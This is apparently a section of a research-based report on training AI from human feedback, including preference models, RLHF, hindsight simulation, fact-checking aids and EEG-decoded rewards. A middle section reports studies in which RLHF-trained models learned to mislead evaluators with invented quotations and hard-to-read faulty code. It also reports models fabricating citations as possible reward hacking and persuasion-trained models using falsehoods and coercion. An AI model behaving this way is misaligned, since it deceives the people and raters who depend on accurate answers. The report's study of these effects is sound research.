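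The cycles are probably real but small. Using the best single score for each model loses 0.0034 of a possible one bit per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after allowing for noise. The Bradley–Terry model loses very little when ranking whole chatbots by popularity. But an average over thousands of everyday prompts gives little reassurance about the rare pair in which one answer has a serious hidden flaw.

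The result is also somewhat fragile. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, p rose to 0.06. The excess was largest on coding prompts, which fits the attention theory, but there was none on mathematics, where answers can also be hard to check. Too few votes remained in each category for a firm conclusion.

Xing stresses that the test doesn't show that attention is the cause. Pooling rankings from people with different tastes can have the same effect. If one person ranks three models A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, even if everyone reads carefully.

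### Preference models without a single score

Whatever causes the cycles, a developer can represent them by replacing the single score for each answer with a pairwise preference model. This model takes two answers together and estimates the chance that a person prefers one to the other, so it allows a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The developer still has to work out how to train a language model without a score to maximise.

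Koriyama and Liang describe an influential method called Nash learning from human feedback, which turns training into a game. Two players each choose how often to give every possible answer, and each tries to produce answers that people would prefer to the other's. Both face the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the solution, neither player can do better by changing its mix of answers, and that mix becomes the target for training.

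In Xing's example, A beats both rivals, so without the penalty the solution is always to give A, but the penalty can change this. If the players compete on log odds, A's average advantage over B is e × (1 − 5 × C's share of the answers). If the model starts by giving all three answers equally often, C's share is a third, so the expression is negative and B has the advantage at first. A gains the advantage only when C's share falls below a fifth. With a strong penalty, it never falls that far, and the method repeats the Bradley–Terry mistake.

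Koriyama and Liang propose a simpler alternative based on a Markov chain. The chain repeatedly draws a new answer based only on the current one, favouring answers that people would prefer to it. The training target is how often each answer comes up in the long run. They prove that if a single score explains all the preferences, this method, the Nash method and RLHF lead to the same result. When cycles are small, the first round of either newer method is nearly the same as RLHF, and the second round makes most of the correction for cycles. If most preference data resemble the Arena votes, the practical gain is likely to be modest.

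These methods represent the votes more faithfully, including the votes of raters who missed the point. A developer can't use them to find out that 52% of the vote would have been 88% if raters had checked the law. Finding that out requires giving raters more time or better information.

### When raters approve of the wrong answer

The answers discussed so far stayed fixed while people judged them, but training shifts a model's answers towards whatever raters approve of. If raters can't check whether an answer is true, they can only judge how convincing it sounds, and a language model can learn to sound convincing.

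Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In a second task, a model of similar size wrote programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

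RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The evaluators also accepted more wrong outputs:

| Task and reward used in training | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

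After RLHF, the model backed its wrong answers with more plausible invented quotations and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators worked at least as hard as before, spending an average of 558 seconds on each program, compared with 540 seconds before RLHF.

A later examination of the code has weakened the conclusion considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story. The language model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have recognised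 a correct answer anyway, so the language model could learn almost nothing except persuasion. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design, because human judges often lack the full text too, but their paper doesn't mention this design choice.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story-question training with the Arena-based reward model, this time using a newer language model. They gave both models the full story and let the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

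Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the original finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after that training still stands. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It shows what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward can check the facts, which corresponds to zero attention in Xing's formula. Chandna and colleagues accept that human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that products trained on their users' ratings have already misled people.

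Two studies from late 2026 are consistent with that incentive but don't establish how strong it is in practice. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model argued cases from historical London criminal trials and was rewarded only for how far it moved a listener's belief about whether to convict. Training made false information, misrepresentation and coercion much more common. However, this setup rewarded persuasion directly, while a preference ranking does so only incidentally.

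Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, examined released open-weight models that nobody had trained to deceive. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in models with only basic training and 56.7% in those with further training. A simple scorer that used only surface features of citations, without checking whether the works existed, scored the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward causes the invention is "possibly, but not proven", because models that have simply learned to follow instructions would also produce more citations when asked.

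### Helping raters see more

One remedy is to ask for the judgement later. People who rate advice immediately are partly rating a prediction of how things will turn out, and the advice itself can make that prediction too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with a shopping assistant that could see every product's features when the customer couldn't. They scored a purchase −1 if it lacked a feature the customer required, and 0 if the customer bought nothing. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

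Training the assistant on immediate reactions steadily raised satisfaction but pushed the usefulness score below zero, so on average the customer would have done better to buy nothing. One assistant trained this way said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer had asked for, when none of the three on offer did. In the alternative, called hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator sees that outcome before judging. The assistant trained with hindsight simulation correctly said that no television met the requirement, and its usefulness score became positive.

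A language model played both the customer and the evaluator in the training data. A separate study with people found that hindsight improved their purchases and satisfaction. The method suits purchases because a customer soon finds out whether a television has the right resolution. The result of career advice would be much harder to simulate convincingly.

The other remedy is to help people check answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Passing only those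 sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave the human raters help from the same AI on these difficult sentences. When the raters saw only the search results and selected evidence, accuracy rose to 91.3% overall, which implies about 85% on the difficult sentences. When they also saw the AI's verdict and its confidence, they relied too much on the AI. In Xing's terms, the evidence raised the raters' attention, while the verdict acted more like a default that pulled them towards the AI's answer, right or wrong.

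As raters gained practice, even evidence, the better kind of help, stopped improving their accuracy, and the versions that displayed the AI's conclusions began to make it worse. A developer who relies on assisted raters would therefore have to keep testing them on sentences whose accuracy is already known, which adds more work to each label.

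## Implicit signals and the decoders that turn them into rewards

Comparisons, prices and assisted ratings all require a person to stop and give a judgment. An implicit signal is a measurement from which a developer tries to infer that judgment. Whether a signal is implicit depends on whether the person intends it as feedback. A frown at a clumsy robot is an implicit signal if a camera happens to record it, but not if the person frowns at the camera to correct the robot.

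Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, classify feedback by how it is converted into a reward. They call feedback explicit if a simple fixed rule converts it, as with a button or a slider, and implicit if a statistical model has to interpret it. Brain recordings are implicit under both definitions. A written complaint is implicit only under theirs, because the writer meant to give a judgement but software has to work out how unhappy the writer is.

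### Three meanings of "implicit"

Researchers use "implicit" for three different properties. Some mean that a signal is involuntary. Others mean that the person doesn't intend it as feedback. *Modeling temporal sequences of cognitive state changes*, for instance, describes brain–computer interfaces that pick up information "not intentionally sent by the user". A third meaning is that the signal takes no added effort. This is the main attraction for Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), who object in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that button presses and preference labels interrupt people and add to their mental load.

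A signal can have one of these properties without the others:

| Signal | Involuntary? | Not meant as feedback? | No added effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's error response in someone told to watch a robot for mistakes | Yes | Partly: the person is watching in order to supply it | No |
| Click on one of several generated pictures | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reader's glance back at a confusing sentence | Partly | Yes | Yes |
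| Frown put on for a camera that trains a robot | No | No | No |

*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) points out that some systems for reading faces and gestures need people to adjust their expressions on purpose.

Brain signals are the most involuntary implicit signals, but they usually require effort from the person giving them. Santaniello and colleagues told their participants to observe an agent and reflect on its performance. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) discarded trials from their driving study, *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, when an eye tracker showed that the driver wasn't looking at the car ahead. Poole and Lee (2021) conclude in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a review of brain signals as feedback, that the person always has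 to pay some attention. A headset therefore saves the person only the effort of clicking.

### From a recording to a reward

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), five people wore EEG caps while watching an agent play simple games on a grid, such as finding its way through a maze. The agent moved every 1.5 seconds. The team wanted to detect the error-related potential (ErrP), an EEG response that occurs when a person makes or notices an error. It typically consists of a negative peak within 300 milliseconds of the error and a positive one soon after.

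The game sent each move to the recording software, which marked its time in the EEG. The team then filtered the recording to keep frequencies between 0.5 and 40 Hz. Other studies clean the signal more thoroughly, because blinks, muscles and mains electricity also produce voltages at the scalp. Zhuang and colleagues replaced faulty channels with estimates from their neighbours, separated the recording into component sources, and removed any that probably did not come from the brain.

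Next, Xu and colleagues cut out an 800-millisecond stretch of signal for each move, using the 200 milliseconds before it as a baseline. They trained the decoder on moves already known to be right or wrong. They averaged the responses to each kind of move to get two templates, and a filter combined the electrodes' signals to make these templates stand out from the background. The decoder scored each new stretch based on how its signals varied with each other and with the templates. A score above a threshold counted as an error response. In the simplest version of the method, the agent then received a penalty in addition to the game's ordinary reward.

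Aligning a brain signal with a move is easy when the move happens all at once. But when a robot arm sweeps across a table, nobody can say when a viewer decides the movement is poor. Kolkhorst, Burgard and Tangermann (2019), in *Learning User Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals*, used two seconds of EEG from the middle of each movement. They also created a precise event by displaying a statement after two movements, such as "Path 2 is better than path 1", which was sometimes false, and decoded the one second of EEG that followed. The fNIRS signal is delayed, so Santaniello and colleagues used windows of roughly 5 to 7 seconds.

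A decoder's output can become a reward in several ways. Kim and colleagues set the reward to 1 minus the decoder's estimated probability of an error response, without applying a threshold, so a probability of 70% gives a reward of 0.3. They combine this with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

Developers can also use decoded judgements to rank outputs. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues that Poole and Lee describe, people watched two clips and silently decided which was better. The computer then picked one at random. An error response meant that the person preferred the other clip, so the result was an ordinary comparison that could train a reward model. Kolkhorst and colleagues ranked movements by counting decoded wins, as in the Borda count, but weighted each win by how far the decoder's probability was from 50%. A win decoded at 90% therefore counts eight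 times as much as one at 55%.

The developer also has to decide what the absence of an error response means. Poole and Lee note that some systems treat it as no feedback and others as approval. If it counts as approval, the system will record approval even when the viewer has stopped paying attention.

### Reading a person or predicting the reaction

Xu and colleagues' simplest method requires someone to wear an EEG cap for as long as the agent is learning. They considered this impractical, so in a second version people watched recorded games before training began. The team fitted a reward function to their decoded reactions, and this function replaced live feedback during training.

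Zhuang and colleagues predicted the brain's response from the scene alone. They recorded EEG from people in a driving simulator, then trained a small neural network to estimate from a sequence of road images whether a driver's brain response would be large. This network supplied part of the driving agent's reward during training, so nobody had to wear electrodes at that stage.

The network is in effect a reward model trained on labels from brain recordings instead of choices. It can score millions of scenes with almost no effort, but it cannot detect a new reaction. If a driver would be alarmed by something missing from the recorded sessions, a live decoder might detect the alarm, whereas the network can only extrapolate from its training scenes. It also predicts how the recorded drivers tended to react, so it loses one advantage of implicit signals, which is that they can come from the user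 whose intent matters.

Kim and colleagues' experiment falls between the two. Their software fed recorded EEG to the decoder as if it were arriving live, but the recordings came from people who had watched a different robot. The experiment tests whether an agent can learn from signals with realistic noise, but not whether people's reactions to this agent's behaviour would be useful.

### Where the known answers come from

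Training a decoder requires calibration labels as well as brain recordings. These labels mark which recordings followed a good action and which followed a bad one. What the decoder learns to estimate depends on who or what supplied the labels.

The labels used to train a decoder often come from the experimenter's script. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, participants watched a simulated robot respond to gestures, and the researchers had programmed 11% of its actions to be wrong. A decoder trained on these labels estimates whether a reaction resembles the reactions to scripted mistakes. The label is the same whether or not the participant noticed the mistake.

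Labels can also come from a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that already performs the task well. Santaniello and colleagues trained ten near-optimal policies, because a task can have several good solutions. They measured how far the agent's action was from each policy's action and averaged the ten distances to get a continuous label. A decoder trained on these labels, which don't depend on the viewer's opinion, estimates the agent's distance from expert play.

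Labels can also come from the participant. *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* describes a guessing game by Ehrlich and Cheng in which participants pressed an arrow key to predict whether a robot would turn its head left, right or up. The robot moved at random, so the key press determined which movements counted as errors. These labels marked failed predictions, not movements the participant disliked. Kolkhorst and colleagues gave every participant the same target movement, labelled the other movements by their distance from it, and changed a label if the participant's button press contradicted it. Their decoder therefore estimated judgements about an assigned goal, not personal taste.

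Suppose a household robot fetches a cup by a slow route that stays well away from a vase. A script might label the trip correct because the robot reached the cup. Policies trained for speed would all pass close to the vase, so the trip would be poor by their standard. The owner might be grateful for the caution or wish the robot would hurry up. Three decoders, each trained on one of these kinds of label, could all be 80% accurate against their own labels and still rate this trip differently.

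Zhuang and colleagues labelled brain responses by size, without using any record of a judgement. They labelled a response "high" if its peak-to-peak size exceeded 1.7 microvolts, a threshold they chose partly because it split the training data in half. Their network predicts the size of a response, and the researchers supplied the claim that a large response is bad by giving it a negative weight in the reward.

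Decoding therefore still requires explicit labelling, but at an earlier stage. Xu and colleagues criticise earlier studies for calibrating on much the same task the agent was meant to learn, which requires knowing the right actions in advance. Xu's team instead calibrated their decoder on one simple game with known answers and used it unchanged on another. If this works in general, developers can collect labels where they are easy to get and use the decoder where they are hard to get. But checking that the decoder works on the new task requires some known answers there too. Poole and Lee add that brain signals differ between people and tasks and can change even from one trial to the next, so a single calibration may not last. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a short review, found 13 relevant studies, all done in laboratories, where experimenters can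 set tasks with known answers.

### When mistakes are rare

An agent that moves every 1.5 seconds gives a viewer 2,400 moves an hour to react to. At the $18 wage used earlier, each reaction costs 0.75 cents, which is less than an AI label, not counting the fitting of the cap or calibration of the decoder. But the decoder will misread many of those reactions, and the damage depends on how often the agent makes a mistake.

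Suppose it makes 10 mistakes in 100 actions, and the decoder is right 80% of the time about both mistakes and correct actions. It detects 8 of the 10 mistakes. It also raises a false alarm on 20% of the 90 correct actions, which is 18. Of its 26 alarms, only 8, or 31%, are real. A decoder that never raised an alarm would be right 90% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a decoder is useful. The proportion of real alarms changes greatly with the number of mistakes:

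| Mistakes per 100 actions | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 19.6 | 8% |

The decoder's alarms become less trustworthy as training succeeds and mistakes become rarer. Experimenters can't fix this just by showing people more mistakes. Poole and Lee report that frequent errors change the brain's response and probably make it harder to detect. Raising the decoder's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more mistakes.

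In the 10% case, each reaction carries about 0.1 bits of information about whether the action was a mistake, or roughly 250 bits an hour. People comparing short video clips would supply 240 to 400 bits an hour if each choice carried a third of a bit, as it did for the experts who judged research reports. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but a faster signal does not necessarily provide more information per hour once noise is taken into account.

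### What averaging can repair

An agent can still learn from alarms that are mostly false. If every alarm carries a penalty of 1, a bad action receives an average penalty of 0.8 and a good one 0.2. Over many repetitions the agent can tell them apart, however rare the bad action is. Combining several reactions to the same action also helps. A majority of nine would be right about 98% of the time. If 10% of actions are bad, that gives 9.8 true alarms and 1.8 false ones per 100 actions, so 85% of alarms would be real. However, an hour of watching would then cover only 267 actions instead of 2,400.

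This calculation assumes that the decoder's mistakes are independent, but some won't be. Many brain decoders rely on the P3, a peak about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising or task-relevant event. Zhuang and colleagues note that a surprising event can produce a similar response even if it is unrelated to the task. If a clever but unusual move startles most viewers, averaging their responses makes the penalty for it more certain. Averaging also can't correct a calibration rule that labelled the wrong actions as mistakes, or reveal a flaw that no viewer noticed. In these cases, more data gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, as it does with votes from inattentive raters.

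Xu and colleagues limit the harm by reducing the weight of the decoded reward during training. The weight starts at 3 and falls to 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240, by which point the agent is learning almost entirely from winning and losing. Developers most need human judgement in tasks that have no such score, and there the agent would have only the decoded reward to learn from.

### Treating behaviour as a choice

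Decoders need calibration because nobody knows in advance how a voltage relates to a reward. For ordinary behaviour, researchers can instead assume a relationship. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating many kinds of human response as a choice from a set of options, which may never have been written down. Each option corresponds to something the robot could do, and the person is more likely to choose options that lead to better robot behaviour:

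P(choosing c) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r(option)) over all the options

Here r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that option c stands for. The constant β, which is unrelated to the penalty constant in RLHF, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, choices are random. When β is 1 and there are two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

Switching a robot off shows how this works. The owner can switch it off, which leaves it standing where it is, or do nothing and let it carry on. Suppose the robot is about to brush past a vase and assigns equal probability to its owner caring about the vase and caring only about speed. Standing still is worth 0 either way, while carrying on is worth −2 if the vase matters and 1 if only speed does. With β at 1, an owner who cares about the vase switches the robot off 88% of the time, and one who cares only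 about speed does so 27% of the time. Being switched off should therefore raise the robot's estimated probability that the vase matters from 50% to 77%. With β at 0.1, it rises only to 54%.

The same reasoning applies to signals that people give unintentionally. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that finds a carpet without footprints and infers that people prefer to walk around it. The formula can also combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, provided that they are independent given the reward.

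Its main assumption is that people choose approximately rationally, according to the reward the robot is trying to learn, from the options the robot assumes they have. If the owner switched the robot off because the phone rang, the owner was choosing between noise and quiet, and the robot's inference about the vase is wrong. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk when the set of options is hidden. They also warn that a robot with a faulty model of people might infer a worse reward than a designer would write by hand.

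Involuntary reactions are harder to treat as choices, since nobody chooses to have an error response. In the second version of their method, Xu and colleagues assumed that viewers compare each move with what they would have done themselves. They modelled the viewer's own policy with the same kind of exponential formula, and fitted it so that moves without an error response were likely and moves with one were unlikely. A reaction can then be used as evidence of what the viewer would have chosen, but only if viewers dislike the moves they wouldn't have made.

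### Using brain data to change a model from the inside

Some work uses brain recordings to change language models without a judgement or a reward. Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, used fMRI scans of ten adults solving 70 logic problems written with made-up words. They gave language models the same problems and fitted a linear map from each model's internal activity to the brain activity in the scans. They used this map to calculate how to change the model's internal activity so that it would predict the scans better. They then either made the change while the model was answering or fine-tuned the model to make it permanent.

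When applied while the models were answering, these changes could correct every wrong answer in the six models tested. That test was lenient because the questions were true-or-false and the team could try changes based on ten people's scans, though changes based on random signals did significantly worse. The fine-tuned models are better evidence. They improved on new problems with more premises or a different order, and most also improved on another type of deduction. Across ten models, accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points.

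The people in the scanner were solving problems, not judging a model's answers, so a decoder can't extract judgments of those answers from their scans. The method can make a model better at deduction, but a developer can't use it to learn which of two valid answers someone would prefer.

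## Reactions to a machine's mistakes, in the brain and on the face

The error-related potential (ErrP) is closer to a judgement than is brain activity recorded during a logic problem, because it follows a person noticing that something has gone wrong. Researchers have used it to train game-playing agents, wheeled robots and robot arms, mostly in simulation. In many of these experiments, however, the researchers had already told the system what counted as success, so it is hard to tell how much the brain signal added.

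### What evokes the response

Poole and Lee put the negative peak of the response 80 to 300 milliseconds after an error and the positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. Researchers believe the response comes mainly from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that helps monitor the results of actions. EEG alone cannot locate activity precisely enough to confirm this, but Xu and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys in which cells in this area became active when an expected reward did not arrive.

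*Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four situations that produce an ErrP: a person makes a mistake, learns that they got something wrong, sees a machine misread their command, or watches another agent make a mistake. Training a robot with the brain signals of someone watching it relies on the last kind, which is also the hardest to decode. The paper reports that published accuracies range from slightly above chance to about 80%, and cites an earlier study of people watching robots that found lower accuracy than for the other kinds.

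Decoding accuracy depends partly on what the person sees. Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), in *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, showed people a square on the left, on the right or at the top of a screen, and asked them to press the matching arrow key. Then, depending on the version of the task, either a cursor moved towards or away from the square, or a small humanoid robot turned its head towards or away from it. The computer chose the wrong direction at random, in 20% of trials in some blocks and 50% in others. The task and timing were the same in both versions, but decoders distinguished right from wrong movements with 90.6% accuracy for the cursor and 69.0% for the robot. About 260 milliseconds after the movement began, the difference between right and wrong movements explained 14% of the variation in the signal at one electrode for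 the cursor, and 4% for the robot.

Ehrlich and Cheng suspect that the robot's movement was harder to take in. Timing could also matter, because the peaks are only about 100 milliseconds apart and will blur if the viewer notices the error sooner in some trials than in others. People who only watch may care less about the outcome than people who have just pressed a key.

Decoders don't always transfer between tasks either. A decoder trained on the cursor and tested on the robot was right 68.3% of the time, but it caught only 35% of the wrong turns. About two-thirds of the turns were correct, so a decoder that never reported an error would have scored almost as well. Xu and colleagues had more success moving between screen games. On their maze game, a decoder trained on the same game had a 0.89 chance of giving a random mistake a higher error score than a random correct move, where 0.5 is guessing.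 The chance was 0.81 for a decoder trained on a game of catching eggs and 0.69 for one trained on a simple cursor game. Researchers were still working on consistency across conditions in 2026, when *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* reported larger gains from pooled training and a new network design when feedback involved several senses or was incongruent.

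### Guiding a robot's first attempts

Akinola and colleagues designed their method to work with a weak decoder. Seven people watched a simulated wheeled robot try to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. To calibrate the decoder, each person first spent 20 minutes watching about 600 moves, which the team labelled right or wrong with a shortest-path algorithm. Each then watched 1,000 new moves over 25 minutes while the decoder classified their reactions. The team used these classifications to train a rough policy that favoured moves without an error response.

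The rough policy then controlled the robot in 80% of practice runs at the start of the main training, and this share fell to zero by halfway. Throughout, a separate policy learned from a sparse reward, which gives little information until the task succeeds or fails: 100 points for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other step. With this reward alone, the robot rarely reached the goal by chance, so it had almost nothing to learn from. The rough policy worked for the five people whose decoders were 60% to 67% accurate, but not for the two whose decoders were 56% and 57% accurate.

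Such poor decoding could be enough because the brain signal only influenced where the robot explored. The sparse reward defined the goal, so decoding errors could waste time without changing the goal. The method therefore works only where a program can recognise success.

### Brain signals against key presses

Viewers could give the same feedback by pressing a key. Xu and colleagues tested this with online workers, who watched an agent move through a maze and pressed one key for right moves and another for wrong ones. The agent moved correctly 80% of the time. At one move every 1.5 seconds, workers identified 74.1% of right moves and 53.4% of wrong ones, after the team excluded workers who had skipped more than half the moves. At one move every half second, these figures fell to 56.4% and 21.6%, and workers' comfort ratings fell from 5.4 to 3.9 out of 7.

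In an analysis of 12 people in the maze game, the decoder correctly identified an average of 70% of right moves and 73% of wrong ones. With the same mix of right and wrong moves that the workers saw, EEG and key presses would each be right about 70% of the time overall, but EEG would catch many more of the mistakes. This supports using ErrPs when feedback has to keep up with a fast agent. The case for replacing key presses in general is weaker, because the team compared anonymous workers at home with supervised volunteers in a laboratory. The workers also said they would have liked 1.5 to 3 seconds or more per move, and a developer who doesn't need live feedback can slow the recording down.

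When Xu and colleagues' method learned from 20 recorded games, it needed an average of 506 reactions per person instead of about 2,070. At 1.5 seconds per reaction, this cut watching time from 52 minutes to 13. The researchers report that the agent learned 2.25 times as fast as it did without human feedback.

Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023), in *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, compared live EEG with key presses using a version of Akinola and colleagues' method. Three people gave feedback through EEG and three through a keyboard as a simulated robot arm moved a block towards a target. The team also trained versions with 30% of the key presses reversed. The score was the success rate, reduced when the arm took a longer path than necessary.

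| Source of feedback | Score |
|---|---|
| None (sparse reward only) | 0.23 |
| EEG, decoder at 0.77 (0.5 is guessing) | 0.59 |
| EEG, decoder at 0.65 | 0.33 |
| EEG, decoder at 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Keyboard, three people | 0.65, 0.62, 0.63 |
| The same three, 30% of presses reversed | 0.69, 0.48, 0.67 |

Feedback helped in most cases, but more accurate feedback didn't reliably help more. The decoder that scored 0.53, close to guessing, did as well as the best one, and two of the three keyboard users' robots did better with some of the presses reversed. With three people per group, chance could explain this. The 0.53 estimate also came from only about 60 test movements, so it may be too low. Another possibility is that almost any consistent policy helps an arm explore, whether or not it reflects anyone's judgement. The comparison didn't include an arm trained on random feedback, which would have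 tested this.

### A robot arm and recordings of another robot

In July 2025, Kim and colleagues moved to a more complicated task, in which a simulated arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a goal past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. They argue that people typically prefer an arm to keep well clear of obstacles, even if this takes longer, and that ErrPs could teach it to do so.

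The team used recordings from 12 people and tested each person's data on a decoder trained on the other 11. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%. They compared three rewards over 150 practice runs of 1,000 steps. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions. The hand-built reward added credit for staying near an optimal path, while the EEG version added 1 minus the decoded probability of an error. In the last third of training, the results were:

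| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency | Deviation from ideal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Hand-built | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Sparse plus decoded EEG | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Path efficiency is the length of the ideal path divided by that of the path taken. The EEG version succeeded far more often than the sparse one, but its paths were no more efficient. Kim and colleagues say this is expected because the aim was to match the user's preferences, not to take the shortest route. However, they didn't measure anyone's preferences, and they defined the ideal path used in the test themselves.

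The recordings of the 12 people came from Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment with the head-turning robot, so they contain no reactions to an arm passing close to a cereal box. Software therefore chose which recording to play after each arm movement, and this choice determined what the reward meant.

Kim and colleagues don't state the rule. They describe the recordings as "time-aligned" and say the software streamed them to the decoder. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives a longer account but doesn't state the rule either. If the software played the recordings in order regardless of what the arm did, the reward had no connection to the arm's behaviour. The reward might have changed how the arm explored, but it couldn't have taught the arm which movements people dislike.

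The software may instead have played a wrong-turn recording whenever the arm did something the programmers counted as a mistake. Suppose their rule was to stay at least 5 centimetres from every obstacle, and the decoder's average error probability was 0.7 for wrong turns and 0.3 for right ones. The arm would then receive an average reward of 0.3 for passing too close and 0.7 for keeping clear. The programmers could have written those two numbers into the reward directly. If they changed the limit to 10 centimetres, the arm would learn a different preference from the same brain recordings.

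The rise in success from 0.00 to 0.39 is easier to explain if the team used a rule like this, because the rule would have supplied the preference and the EEG only realistic noise. Replacing the recordings with random errors at the decoder's error rate would test this explanation. At most, the experiment shows that an arm can learn from a noisy version of a judgement someone already programmed.

### How heavily to weight the signal

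A developer who adds a decoded signal to another reward has to decide how much weight to give the signal. In the July experiment, Kim and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.7 worked best. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), a follow-up published in November, used a similar arm, the same source of recordings and longer training. It changed the decoded reward to 0.5 minus the probability of an error, which gives a bonus when that probability is below 50% and a penalty when it is above.

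| Weight on the EEG signal | Success rate | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

According to the follow-up, a moderate weight gives the arm useful guidance, while a high one amplifies the signal's noise and makes the arm too cautious. Average collisions were lowest at a weight of 0.5, which fits this explanation. But the spreads are so wide that the ranking of the weights is uncertain. An average of 0.37 would have a spread of 0.48 if every test had ended in complete success or complete failure. The actual spread was 0.45, so most tests must have gone very well or very badly.

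The rise from 0.22 to 0.37 could be luck, depending on how many independent training runs are behind each average. With 60 runs each (12 people times five random starting points), the difference would be about twice its standard error. But the arm without EEG doesn't depend on any person, so its average may rest on only five runs, and the difference would then be smaller than its standard error. The team also chose the weight of 0.3 because it did best, and the best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is. They then used this weight with all 12 people's recordings and report faster learning for nearly all of them.

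The follow-up does not solve the matching problem. It describes the recordings as "streamed sequentially", with a new reward at every step. Ehrlich and Cheng collected about 500 robot trials per person, and training lasted 250,000 steps, so each recording would have had to be used about 500 times.

### When there is no error response

A missing ErrP may reflect inattention rather than approval. Akinola and colleagues suggest that low engagement could explain their two failed decoders, and Vukelić and colleagues suggest the same for one of their participants.

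Both of Kim's reward formulas treat a low error probability as approval. Suppose an attentive viewer's EEG gives an average error probability of 0.2 after good moves and 0.7 after bad ones. Under the July formula, good moves earn 0.8 and bad ones 0.3. If the viewer stops paying attention half the time, and the decoder gives 0.2 at those times, bad moves earn 0.55 on average. The difference between good and bad moves halves because the agent gets extra reward for bad moves the viewer didn't notice.

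Counting a missing response as no feedback only partly solves this. When the only feedback is a penalty, an agent still learns to favour mistakes that people overlook, because those mistakes aren't penalised. It is safer to discard moves made while the viewer wasn't paying attention, as Zhuang and colleagues did in their driving study.

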